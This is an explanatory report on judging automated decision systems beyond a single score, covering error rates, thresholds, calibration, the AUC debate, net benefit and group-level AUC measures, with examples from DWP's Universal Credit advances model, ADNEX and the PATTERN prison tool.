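# Evaluating the fairness and accuracy of automated decision systems beyond a single score

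## Scores, thresholds and errors in automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes decisions about individual people, together with the procedure it is part of. Governments and companies use such systems to help decide who gets bail, a job interview, a loan or extra medical care, which benefit claims staff should check, and which reports of child neglect need a visit. Many of these systems rely on prediction. A developer uses past records to build a model that gives each person a *risk score*, a number that should rise with the chance of a stated outcome, such as missing a court date or defrauding a benefit office. The organisation using the system then treats people with high scores differently from people with low ones.

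Developers and agencies often defend automated decision systems with a single summary number. Even if the number is correct, it can leave out most of what an affected person would want to know, including how often the system is wrong about people like them. Working out what is missing requires a little arithmetic and a few terms that are easy to confuse.

### Software that decides and software that advises

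The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. It uses a model to score requests for advances, which are payments to new claimants who cannot wait for their first regular payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the 2024/25 financial year. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing a second model in November 2026 that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says its staff make the decisions in both cases.

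The barristers' magazine Counsel distinguishes automated decision-making with some human input from automated decision-making with none. One system can do both. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, DWP states that the model does no automated decision-making, because an employee reviews every request that the model rates as high risk. But in the same record, DWP also mentions requests that it approves automatically. So a person is involved in every refusal, but software alone may approve a request. Automatic approvals matter later because nobody has looked at those requests, though few people will complain about being approved.

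In the parliamentary exchange *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), a Conservative MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what share DWP had upheld. The minister gave no figures and answered that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Software does score claimants for fraud, as the advances model shows, but DWP probably does not count a check before payment as an investigation.

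The term "automated decision system" here covers software that only advises as well as software that decides, because an advisory score can still determine which people a human checks.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman who has just claimed Universal Credit asks for an advance because her rent is due before her first payment. The benefit system sends her claim data to the model in real time, and the model returns a single score, the probability that her request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on the characteristics of earlier claims and the outcomes of earlier requests. If her score is at or above a *threshold*, the system flags her request for review. DWP's record doesn't give the threshold, and the department withholds the model's design, its datasets and the number of requests it scores, citing an exemption in freedom of information law.

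The flag sends her request to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or know that the model picked this request. DWP mixes flagged requests with a control group of others to guard against human bias. If the employee declines, she can appeal or simply ask again, and her underlying claim continues separately. If the employee approves, she has lost some time. DWP puts the median delay at one day more than for an automatically approved request, though the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. DWP defends the system partly by comparing it with the previous process, which required every claimant to attend an appointment in person before receiving an advance.

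The outcome comes last, and DWP may not learn it. For a flagged request, DWP has the employee's decision. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a July 2025 fairness assessment with the same title as the later record, counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses payment. An honest request that the employee wrongly refused would therefore count as a fraud caught. An unflagged request usually gets no check, and a successful fraud can look the same in DWP's data as an honest request.

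In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the MPs who scrutinise public spending, DWP's senior official acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025). It instead infers the level from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024/25 runs from £0 to £60 million, or up to about 7.5% of the £0.8 billion of advances. DWP can count refusals, however, and over three years its staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, gives a similar estimate of £4.4 million saved since May 2022.

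### A thousand requests

Showing how errors work requires knowing the truth about every case, so this example is invented. Of 1,000 requests for an advance, 100 are fraudulent. The system flags 240 requests, 60 of which are fraudulent. A *confusion matrix* is a table that sorts cases by what the system did and what was true.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 240 |
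| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" only means flagged. It is rarely good news for the person concerned.

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group for whom the outcome occurs, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. It does not depend on the software.

*Accuracy* is the share of people the system sorted correctly, (60 + 720) / 1,000, or 78%. Because it combines the 60 fraudsters the system caught with the 720 honest people it did not flag, it doesn't show how accurate the system is for either group.

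The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flagged, here 60 / 100, or 60%. In a fraud system, this is the share of offenders who get caught. In child protection, it would be the share of children in danger whom the system flagged, and the other 40% would be children whom nobody visited.

The *false positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, matters more to an honest claimant. Here it is 180 / 900, so someone who has done nothing wrong has a 20% chance of being flagged.

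The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome. Here it is 180 / 240, or 75%, so the employee reviewing the flagged files would find that three in four belong to honest people.

The last two rates are often confused because they count the same 180 people and differ only in the denominator. An agency could say that its system wrongly flags 20% of honest claimants, a critic could reply that 75% of its flags are wrong, and both would be right.

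An agency in DWP's position can't calculate all of these. The fairness assessment uses the share of scored requests that the model flagged (24% in the invented case) and the share of flagged requests that staff confirmed as fraudulent (25%, which is one minus the false discovery rate). Both measures require only the top row of the matrix and the grand total. The true and false positive rates also require knowing how many unflagged requests were fraudulent, and DWP has limited information about that.

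DWP also reports that the model is about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group, based on staff decisions about each group. Presumably this is a ratio of two confirmation rates. The equivalent in the invented case is 2.5, since a quarter of flagged requests are fraudulent, compared with a tenth of all requests. A ratio like this is evidence that the scores carry information, but an honest claimant can't learn much from it without the base rate. A threefold improvement means that 30% of flags are right if 10% of requests are fraudulent, but only 3% are right if 1% of requests are fraudulent.

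### The system that flags nobody

Switching the system off would raise accuracy from 78% to 90%. With no flags, there would be no false positives, and all 100 frauds would get through. The 900 honest requests would count as correctly sorted, giving an accuracy of 900 / 1,000. If only 1% of requests were fraudulent, flagging nothing would be 99% accurate.

Accuracy is misleading here for two reasons. When the outcome is rare, the figure mostly reflects people without it. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, so a needless check on an honest person counts as much as missing a fraud or a child at risk. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) describes how these two problems led researchers to look for a replacement in the 1990s. For a rare outcome, an accuracy figure on its own is close to worthless. Evaluators should at least compare it with the accuracy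 of flagging nobody.

### Moving the threshold

The confusion matrix shows a system at one threshold. Behind it are the scores. Suppose the model gave each of the 1,000 requests one of four scores:

| Score | People | Fraudulent | Honest | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 450 | 9 | 441 | 2% |
| 10% | 310 | 31 | 279 | 10% |
| 20% | 180 | 36 | 144 | 20% |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 | 40% |

A threshold of 20% flags the bottom two rows of this table, 240 people, and produces the matrix above. Other thresholds produce other matrices from exactly the same scores:

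| Threshold | People flagged | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 550 | 53% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 20% | 240 | 78% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 60 | 89% | 24% | 4% | 60% |

The model is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. Accuracy rises with the threshold and reaches its maximum of 90% when the threshold is so high that the system flags no one, because even the highest-scoring group contains more honest people than fraudulent ones.

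Somebody has to choose the threshold by judging how bad each kind of mistake is. Raising it from 10% to 20% spares 279 honest people a review and lets 31 more frauds through, which is nine people spared for each extra fraud. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a review does to an honest person and what a fraud costs the public, and the table measures neither. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that every threshold carries a value judgement about how harmful a wrong classification is. They add that many real systems use several thresholds to divide people into risk categories, each with a different level of intervention, which means there are several such judgements to defend.

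### Calibration

In every row of the table of scores, the first and last columns match. For example, 20% of the people who scored 20% had made fraudulent requests. This agreement between predicted and observed rates is called *calibration*. Real data rarely match exactly. In a group of 60 people with a true rate of 40%, chance alone could easily produce 20 or 28 fraud cases instead of the expected 24.

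How well scores are calibrated is separate from how well they rank people. Doubling every score and the threshold would give the four groups scores of 4%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The system would flag the same people and every error rate would stay the same, but the scores would now be badly calibrated, because only 40% of requests in the group scored 80% are fraudulent. If all 1,000 people instead had a score of 10%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the people made fraudulent requests, but useless for choosing whom to check.

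How much calibration matters depends on whether the decision-maker sees the score. DWP's employees never see it, so an inflated score harms a claimant only if it pushes her over the threshold. A judge who reads that a defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending may base a decision on that figure.

### Two meanings of "discrimination"

Statisticians use "discrimination" to mean how well scores separate people with the outcome from people without it, so a technical report may praise a model for its excellent discrimination. In law and everyday speech, the word means unfair treatment of people because of traits such as race, sex or age. DWP uses it this way when it reports "minimal concerns of discrimination" in its fairness assessment. A model can separate fraudulent cases from honest ones very well and also treat some group unfairly, or do neither. To avoid confusion, from here on this report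 uses "discrimination" only for unfair treatment and calls the statistical quality *ranking power*.

Unfair treatment is also harder to establish than ranking power, because checking the model's inputs is not enough. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into concerns that the advances model disadvantaged some nationalities. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA closed the matter after DWP showed it, partly through classified material, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Yet DWP had found that the model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to reject their requests once flagged. A model can produce different results for different groups without any record of who belongs to which, if other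 facts about their claims differ.

Ranking power, by contrast, has a standard measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. For the thousand requests above, the AUC is about 0.77 if a tie counts as half.

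## What AUC measures and what it leaves out

The thousand invented requests have an AUC of about 0.77, which is a probability about pairs of people. The "curve" in the name is a graph covering every threshold an agency could choose, and it isn't obvious why the area under it should equal that probability.

### Drawing the curve

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows how the true positive rate and the false positive rate change as the threshold moves. The name comes from signal detection theory, where researchers first used these curves in work on radio signals, according to Cortes and Mohri's *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*.

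To draw one for the thousand requests, start with a threshold so high that the system flags nobody. Both rates are zero, which gives a point in the bottom left corner. Then lower the threshold one score at a time and plot the new pair of rates:

| Lowest score flagged | False positive rate (across) | True positive rate (up) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
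| 10% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines completes the curve. If the scores carried no information, the system would flag honest and fraudulent requests at equal rates, so the curve would follow the diagonal and the area under it would be 0.5. With perfect scores, the curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top, giving an area of 1.

The four line segments divide the area into four vertical slices. The slice between 0.20 and 0.51, for instance, is 0.31 wide and has an average height of 0.755, so its area is 0.234. The areas of the four slices add up to 0.774.

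Each slice also represents a set of pairs, each with one honest and one fraudulent request. The slice with a width of 0.31 covers the honest requests that scored 10%, which are 31% of all honest requests. Its left edge is 0.60 high, the share of frauds that scored more than 10%. Its right edge is 0.91 high because it also includes the frauds that scored exactly 10%, so averaging the two heights counts ties as half. The slice's area is therefore the chance that a random honest request scored 10%, multiplied by the chance that a random fraud outranks it. The slices together cover every score an honest request can have, so their total area is the chance that a random fraud outranks a random honest request. Counting pairs directly gives the same answer. With ties counted as half, the fraudulent request ranks higher in 69,660 of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, or 77.4%.

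This calculation uses only the order of the scores. It doesn't use the threshold the agency set or the share of requests that are fraudulent.

### Ten people, two rankings

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use an example to show that a model can rank people better but make worse decisions. Two models each rank ten people, five with the outcome (+) and five without (−), from lowest score to highest. Each model flags the five people it scores highest.

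| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | − − − + + | − − + + + |
| Model B | + − − − − | + + + + − |

The five positives and five negatives form 25 pairs. In A's ranking, the top three positives outrank all five negatives and the other two outrank three each, so the positive ranks higher in 21 pairs and the AUC is 0.84. But A classifies only six of the ten people correctly, an accuracy of 60%. In B's ranking, four positives outrank four negatives each and the fifth outranks none, so the positive ranks higher in 16 pairs and the AUC is only 0.64, yet B's accuracy is 80%.

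B makes only two mistakes, but they are extreme. It gives the lowest score to a person with the outcome and the highest score to a person without it. A mistake lowers AUC more when it ranks someone on the wrong side of more people, whereas every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount.

The example shows only that choosing a model by AUC can give the wrong one for a particular threshold. The paper points out that lowering A's threshold by one place raises its accuracy to 70%. Moving it two places in either direction raises it to 80%, which is also the best B can do at any threshold. The paper's other pair of rankings is more convincing. With the best threshold for each, the ranking with an AUC of 0.88 reaches 80% accuracy, while the one with an AUC of 0.84 reaches 90%.

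Even so, some agencies should prefer A to B, because A can catch all five people with the outcome by flagging seven people, while B has to flag all ten. If the outcome were serious harm to a child, this difference might matter more than accuracy at the middle threshold.

### Halving every score

Suppose a programming error halves the scores for all thousand requests, so that 2%, 10%, 20% and 40% become 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. This ruins calibration, just as doubling the scores did, but the scores in every pair keep the same order, so the AUC is still 0.774.

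If the agency keeps its threshold at 20%, the system flags 60 people instead of 240 and catches 24 frauds instead of 60. AUC does not reflect this change, and accuracy is more misleading because it rises from 78% to 89%.

In medicine, AUC's insensitivity to the size of a model's estimates could be dangerous. ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. More generally, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, which may not be the version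 in use.

### Thresholds as judgements about cost

When scores are calibrated, a decision threshold implies how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Let H_FN be the harm from a missed case and H_FP the harm from a false alarm. For a person with probability p of having the outcome, the expected harm is p × H_FN if they are not flagged and (1 − p) × H_FP if they are. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected harm of not flagging is at least as large as that of flagging. At a threshold of 0.2, the two are equal when p = 0.2, so 0.2 × H_FN = 0.8 × H_FP, which means a missed case is treated as four times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.1 implies that it is nine times as bad, and a threshold of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad.

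For a whole population, the total is:

Expected cost = n_yes × C_FN × (1 − TPR) + n_no × C_FP × FPR

Here n_yes and n_no are the numbers of people with and without the outcome, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print this formula with the two counts swapped. At the 20% threshold, their version would give 360 missed frauds, although only 100 of the thousand requests are fraudulent.

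The table below applies the correct formula, with a false alarm costing 1 unit.

| Lowest score flagged | Missed frauds | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 2 | Cost if a miss costs 6 | Cost if a miss costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 40% | 76 | 36 | **188** | 492 | 948 |
| 20% | 40 | 180 | 260 | **420** | 660 |
| 10% | 9 | 459 | 477 | 513 | **567** |
| 2% | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

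The best threshold (in bold) falls from 40% to 20% to 10% as a missed fraud becomes more serious, while the AUC stays at 0.774. Because these scores take only four values, flagging every case that scores 20% or higher is the best policy for any ratio between four and nine.

Experts can disagree about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each woman who needed one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two women who needed one.

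Some agencies set their threshold by how many cases they can handle, not by the cost of errors. If a fraud team can review only 240 files, its threshold is the 240th-highest score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that AUC is best suited to cases where an agency can act on only a limited number of people but doesn't yet know how many. If the decisions are independent of each other, they recommend measures based on the cost of errors.

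### The case against AUC and the reply

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object that developers commonly choose the model with the highest AUC before they consider thresholds. They argue that this treats a policy choice as a technical one. In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues reply that the problems are real but that AUC does not cause them. Both sides have a stake in the debate. Three of the five people who wrote the original paper worked at the American Civil Liberties Union, which has publicly criticised one of the tools the paper discusses. Baker, Bosch and colleagues have used AUC in many of their own papers, and two of them helped build models that schools use to predict which pupils will drop out.

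The critics start from the premise that people read a higher AUC as higher accuracy, which the ten-person example shows is a mistake. Baker and colleagues answer that accuracy has well-known faults and is a poor standard for judging AUC. They add that reports for general readers often use "accuracy" loosely to mean how well a model predicts. One education report that the critics accuse of confusing AUC with accuracy explains in a footnote that it measures accuracy by AUC.

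The reply is right that accuracy shouldn't be the standard for judging other measures, because it can get worse when a model's probabilities improve. After Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's calibration, its probabilities were closer to the truth, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The footnote doesn't help much, though, because a school official who reads that a model is "accurate" will probably think about how often it is right, which AUC doesn't measure.

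The premise about thresholds is stronger, because AUC summarizes the whole curve and so discards the information an agency needs to compare models at the threshold it will use. Baker and colleagues reply that relying on any single metric is bad practice, and that researchers often report several. They also argue that choosing the best of many candidate models requires a number to rank them by. Where only some thresholds are plausible, they suggest *partial AUC*, the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

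Much of this is fair, and the critics themselves recommend choosing metrics to fit the task, "which may or may not include AUC". They don't call for the ban that the reply sometimes attributes to them. But "any lone metric fails" doesn't mean that all metrics fail equally. Expected cost at a stated threshold is also a single number that developers can use to sort models. Partial AUC does little to answer the criticism either. Van Calster and colleagues reject it because a rule such as "find at least 90% of cancers" sounds reasonable but can require very different thresholds, and so imply very different costs, depending on the base rate and the model.

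Critics complain that AUC doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, which matters especially when several thresholds divide people into low, medium and high risk. Defenders of AUC reply that accuracy and every other measure based on a threshold have the same limitation, and that a developer who cares about calibration should measure it separately. The example of the halved scores supports this reply. Even though other measures share the limitation, it is a good reason to report calibration alongside AUC rather than rely on AUC alone.

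The two sides talk past each other most on rare outcomes. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues say that AUC becomes a noisier estimate when few people have the outcome. Baker and colleagues concede this but cite experiments in which accuracy rose misleadingly as one class became rarer, while AUC stayed the same or fell. Both are correct. By the standard formula for its sampling error, the AUC of 0.774 has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.83 with 100 frauds among 1,000 requests. With 10 frauds among 100 requests, the interval would be about 0.60 to 0.95. (The reply also claims that accuracy has no simple formula for its interval. It does, because on a fixed test set accuracy is just a proportion.)

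AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is, which is useful for comparing models across datasets but can hide much that matters to the people affected. Suppose only 1% of requests were fraudulent and the scores separated fraudulent from honest requests as well as before. The AUC would still be 0.774, but at the 20% threshold the system would flag 6 fraudulent and 198 honest requests out of every thousand received, and the false discovery rate would rise from 75% to 97%.

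Both papers reject calling an AUC "good" just because it passes a fixed value. The critics found that the hiring company HireVue took values above 0.60 to suggest a model separates two classes "fairly well", while the education report treated 0.70 as a sign of strong fit, citing a 2005 article. Baker and colleagues found no such recommendation in that article.

Some of the critics' other examples concern failures that no measure of prediction would have detected, such as a Wisconsin dropout-warning system that predicted well but did not raise graduation rates. The reply is right about those cases, but it doesn't address the objection to choosing a model by AUC before anyone has discussed how harmful each kind of error would be. A developer with even a rough idea of those harms has a better way to choose a model than by AUC.

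### From AUC to an error rate

The critics' paper includes a table meant to convert AUC into something an official would understand. It lists the expected AUC for each error rate (the share of people sorted wrongly) and each degree of imbalance between people with and without the outcome. The critics use it to infer that a US prison tool with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 has an error rate of around 7.5% in the average case.

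The table comes from a formula by Cortes and Mohri, who assume that all rankings with the same number of errors are equally likely. Under that assumption, a missed fraud is as likely to be at the very bottom of the ranking as just below the threshold. In practice, models' mistakes tend to cluster near the threshold, where the cases are hardest to tell apart.

For a base rate of 10%, the table pairs an AUC of 0.76 with an error rate of 5%. The thousand requests have an AUC of 0.774, but no threshold brings their error rate below 10%, the rate for flagging nobody. A threshold of 40% gives an error rate of 11%, for which the table implies an AUC below 0.5, worse than chance.

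The mismatch is starker in Cortes and Mohri's own experiments. On the Page-blocks dataset, in which one class made up about 10% of the examples, their method had an error rate of 8% and an AUC of 0.985, while the table would suggest an AUC of around 0.6. Huang (2015), in *A Simulation Study for Evaluating the Area Under the ROC Curve*, tested the formula on simulated data and found that it always underestimated the AUC, most of all when one class was much rarer than the other. Huang concluded that real settings rarely meet the equal-likelihood assumption.

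If the formula underestimates the AUC for each error rate, then using it in reverse underestimates the error rate for each AUC, so the critics' estimate of the prison tool's error rate is too low. About 15% of the people in that sample had the outcome, so flagging nobody would be wrong 15% of the time. If the scores of people with and without the outcome followed two bell curves of equal spread, with an AUC of 0.77, no threshold would bring the error rate below about 14%. The table should be abandoned, but its failure supports the paper's broader warning that nobody can infer an error rate from an AUC.

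### Other summary numbers

The statistician David Hand's deeper objection to AUC is that using it implies judgements nobody made about how serious each kind of error is. In Flores and colleagues' formulation, the AUC of a calibrated model is one minus a rescaled average of the loss from its errors across many thresholds. The average weights each threshold by the share of people to whom the model gives that score.

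For the thousand requests, 45% of the weight falls on a threshold of 2%, where a missed fraud counts as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Only 6% falls on a threshold of 40%. No official chose these weights, and they would differ for a rival model with a different spread of scores. Hand's alternative, the *H-measure*, applies one fixed distribution of cost ratios to every model (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*).

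AUC can be defended as the probability of ranking a pair correctly, which is a clear quantity that involves no costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos replied in a later paper that the inconsistency doesn't depend on reading AUC in terms of costs. The problem arises when people use AUC to judge which model will make better decisions, because agencies don't make decisions by comparing pairs. The H-measure fixes the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the distribution of costs, and the measure is harder to explain to non-specialists.

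The *precision-recall area* is often used instead of AUC when the outcome is rare. It summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (one minus the false discovery rate), and recall is another name for the true positive rate. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) shows that rarity is not a good reason to prefer this measure to AUC. Swapping two neighbouring people whom a model has ranked in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top.

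That preference can favour groups with higher base rates, whose members tend to fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and similar starting AUCs. At each step they tried up to 15 random reshufflings of the scores and kept the best. Choosing by precision-recall area improved the rankings for the higher-base-rate group and worsened them for the other, while choosing by AUC improved them for both. The effect was milder on four real datasets, with mixed results where the groups' base rates were close. Precision-recall area still makes sense for picking a few promising drug molecules to test, where only the top of the list matters and fairness between groups is not a concern.

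Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical prediction and judged AUC more favourably than its critics did. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC), since it measures how well a model ranks people and was never meant to reflect costs. But they add that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful. The final version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (The Lancet Digital Health, December 2025), recommends that every report include AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for people with and without the outcome, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit.

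*Net benefit* is the share of people who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold. The multiplier is the cost ratio from earlier: at a threshold of 20% it is 1/4, so four false alarms cancel out one caught fraud. For the thousand requests:

| Threshold | Using the model | Flagging everyone | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
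| 10% | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.015 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.01 is equivalent to one extra true positive per 100 people with no added false alarms, according to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025). So at a threshold of 20%, using the model is equivalent to catching 15 frauds per thousand requests with no added false alarms. At 40% it has no net benefit, and the agency might as well switch it off. A model with an AUC of 0.774 can produce either result, depending on the threshold.

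Even a model that ranks patients very well can offer only a modest gain over treating everyone, as ADNEX shows. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to correctly treating about 1.4 more malignant tumours per 100 women. ADNEX would spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but miss 20 cancers, and at this threshold each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations.

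*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves that, for a given set of thresholds, a higher AUC raises the maximum possible area under the net benefit curve but not the minimum, so a good ranking makes useful decisions possible but doesn't guarantee them. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) splits net benefit into a part that depends on precision and a part that depends on calibration, and finds that poor calibration reduces net benefit most when a model selects many people. When an agency can give a plausible range of costs but not an exact ratio, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost of errors over only that range.

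All of these measures need someone to judge how bad each error is, which is harder outside medicine. A doctor weighing a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation is trying to help the patient either way. In a benefit check, a false alarm can leave an honest claimant late with the rent, while a missed fraud loses public money. If the department running the model sets the relative weight of these errors by itself, it is deciding how much the claimant's late rent matters compared with its own losses.

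## How a good overall AUC can hide a group's failure

The AUC of 0.774 for the thousand requests is an average over 90,000 pairs, each with one fraudulent and one honest request. If the claimants belong to two groups, A and B, some pairs are within A, some are within B, and the rest compare a member of A with a member of B. Pairs within a small group are a tiny part of this average, so a system can fail that group almost completely without changing the overall AUC much.

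### Splitting AUC by group

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the exact relationship. Let p_i be the share of people with the outcome who belong to group i, and q_j the share of people without it who belong to group j. Let AUC_ij be the chance that a random person with the outcome from group i scores higher than a random person without it from group j. Then:

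AUC = the sum, over every i and j, of p_i × q_j × AUC_ij

Suppose B makes up 10% of the people with the outcome and 10% of those without. B then has 10 frauds and 90 honest requests among the thousand, which form 900 pairs, or 1% of the total. Suppose also that the system ranks A's members well, with an AUC of 0.80, but that its scores for B are random. B's frauds and honest requests both have the same spread of scores as A's honest requests.

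| With the outcome | Without the outcome | Share of pairs | Chance of the right order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.648 |
| A | B | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.072 |
| B | A | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| B | B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | | 1.00 | | **0.77** |

The scores carry no information about who in B is committing fraud, yet the overall AUC is only 0.03 lower than it would be if the system worked equally well for everyone. A drop that small is easy to miss in a sample of a thousand requests, where the 95% interval for a similar AUC ran from 0.72 to 0.83. Only the last row compares B's members with each other, and it would contribute only 0.01 even if the system ranked them perfectly.

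The effect on B is much larger once the agency sets a threshold. A threshold that flags 20% of A's honest requests also flags 20% of B's honest requests and 20% of B's frauds. It catches about 64% of A's frauds if the scores of A's honest and fraudulent requests follow bell curves of equal spread. In child protection, a failure like this would leave four in five of B's endangered children without a visit.

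The weight of a group's own pairs in the overall AUC is its share of the positive cases times its share of the negative cases, so the weight shrinks faster than the group does. A group with 30% of each supplies 9% of the pairs, and a group with 5% of each supplies only 0.25%.

### A high AUC from group membership alone

Pairs of people from different groups can also make a system look better than it is. For example, group A might have 80 people with the outcome and 20 without, and group B might have 20 with it and 80 without. A model gives everyone in A a score of 80% and everyone in B a score of 20%.

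Everyone in the same group gets the same score, so both group AUCs are 0.5. But in 64% of all pairs, the person with the outcome is from A and the person without it is from B, and the model ranks all of these pairs correctly. The overall AUC is 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.80. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, although the model uses only each person's group.

An agency that reported only the overall AUC and a calibration check would miss this, but one that also reported an AUC for each group would see it immediately. However, finding equal AUCs across groups does not mean that the system treats the groups equally.

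### Equal AUCs, unequal errors

Here are the scores of eight people. B's scores are the same as A's with 0.3 added.

| | Without the outcome | With the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Group B | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 1.0 |

Within each group, everyone with the outcome scores higher than everyone without it, so both AUCs are 1. At a threshold of 0.45, the system flags all four people with the outcome, but also the member of B who scored 0.6 and does not have the outcome. The false positive rate is therefore 0 in A and one half in B.

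Kallus and Zhou propose a measure for pairs of people from different groups, which group AUCs leave out. The *xAUC* (cross-AUC) of A against B is the probability that a random person with the outcome from A scores higher than a random person without it from B. It is AUC_ij in the formula above when i and j are different groups. In the example, A's members with the outcome score 0.5 and 0.7, and B's members without it score 0.4 and 0.6. The person from A scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the xAUC of A against B is 0.75. B's members with the outcome score 0.8 and 1.0, and A's members without it score 0.1 and 0.3, so the xAUC of B against A is 1. The two group AUCs (both 1) and the two xAUCs have equal weight here, so the overall AUC is their average, 0.94.

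Real data can show the same pattern. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the Framingham study to predict heart disease within ten years, and its AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. Men who developed the disease outranked women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, but women who developed it outranked men who did not in only 73.7%. If a clinic used these scores to decide whom to treat first, women who were going to become ill would more often wait behind men who were not. The gap was about the same size when they used an algorithm that optimises ranking directly. With data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, the model's AUC was slightly higher for Black than for white defendants, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were at a disadvantage in the cross-group comparisons.

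An xAUC gap doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, though. Suppose a model uses only two scores, and both are exactly right in both groups:

| | Scored 10% | Scored 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people, 8 with the outcome | 20 people, 10 with the outcome |
| Group B | 20 people, 2 with the outcome | 80 people, 40 with the outcome |

Counting ties as half, the xAUC is 0.43 for people in A with the outcome against people in B without it, and 0.92 for people in B with the outcome against people in A without it. The gap exists because more of B's members are at high risk, so even those without the outcome tend to have high scores. They are still worse off than people in A without the outcome, but the model has no error to correct.

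### A "neutral" prison tool

The US Justice Department has cited group AUCs as evidence that PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) is racially neutral. The tool scores people in federal prisons on their risk of being rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release. It adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record and completed programmes. Each sex has its own two scales, one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending. Score thresholds divide people into minimum, low, medium and high risk.

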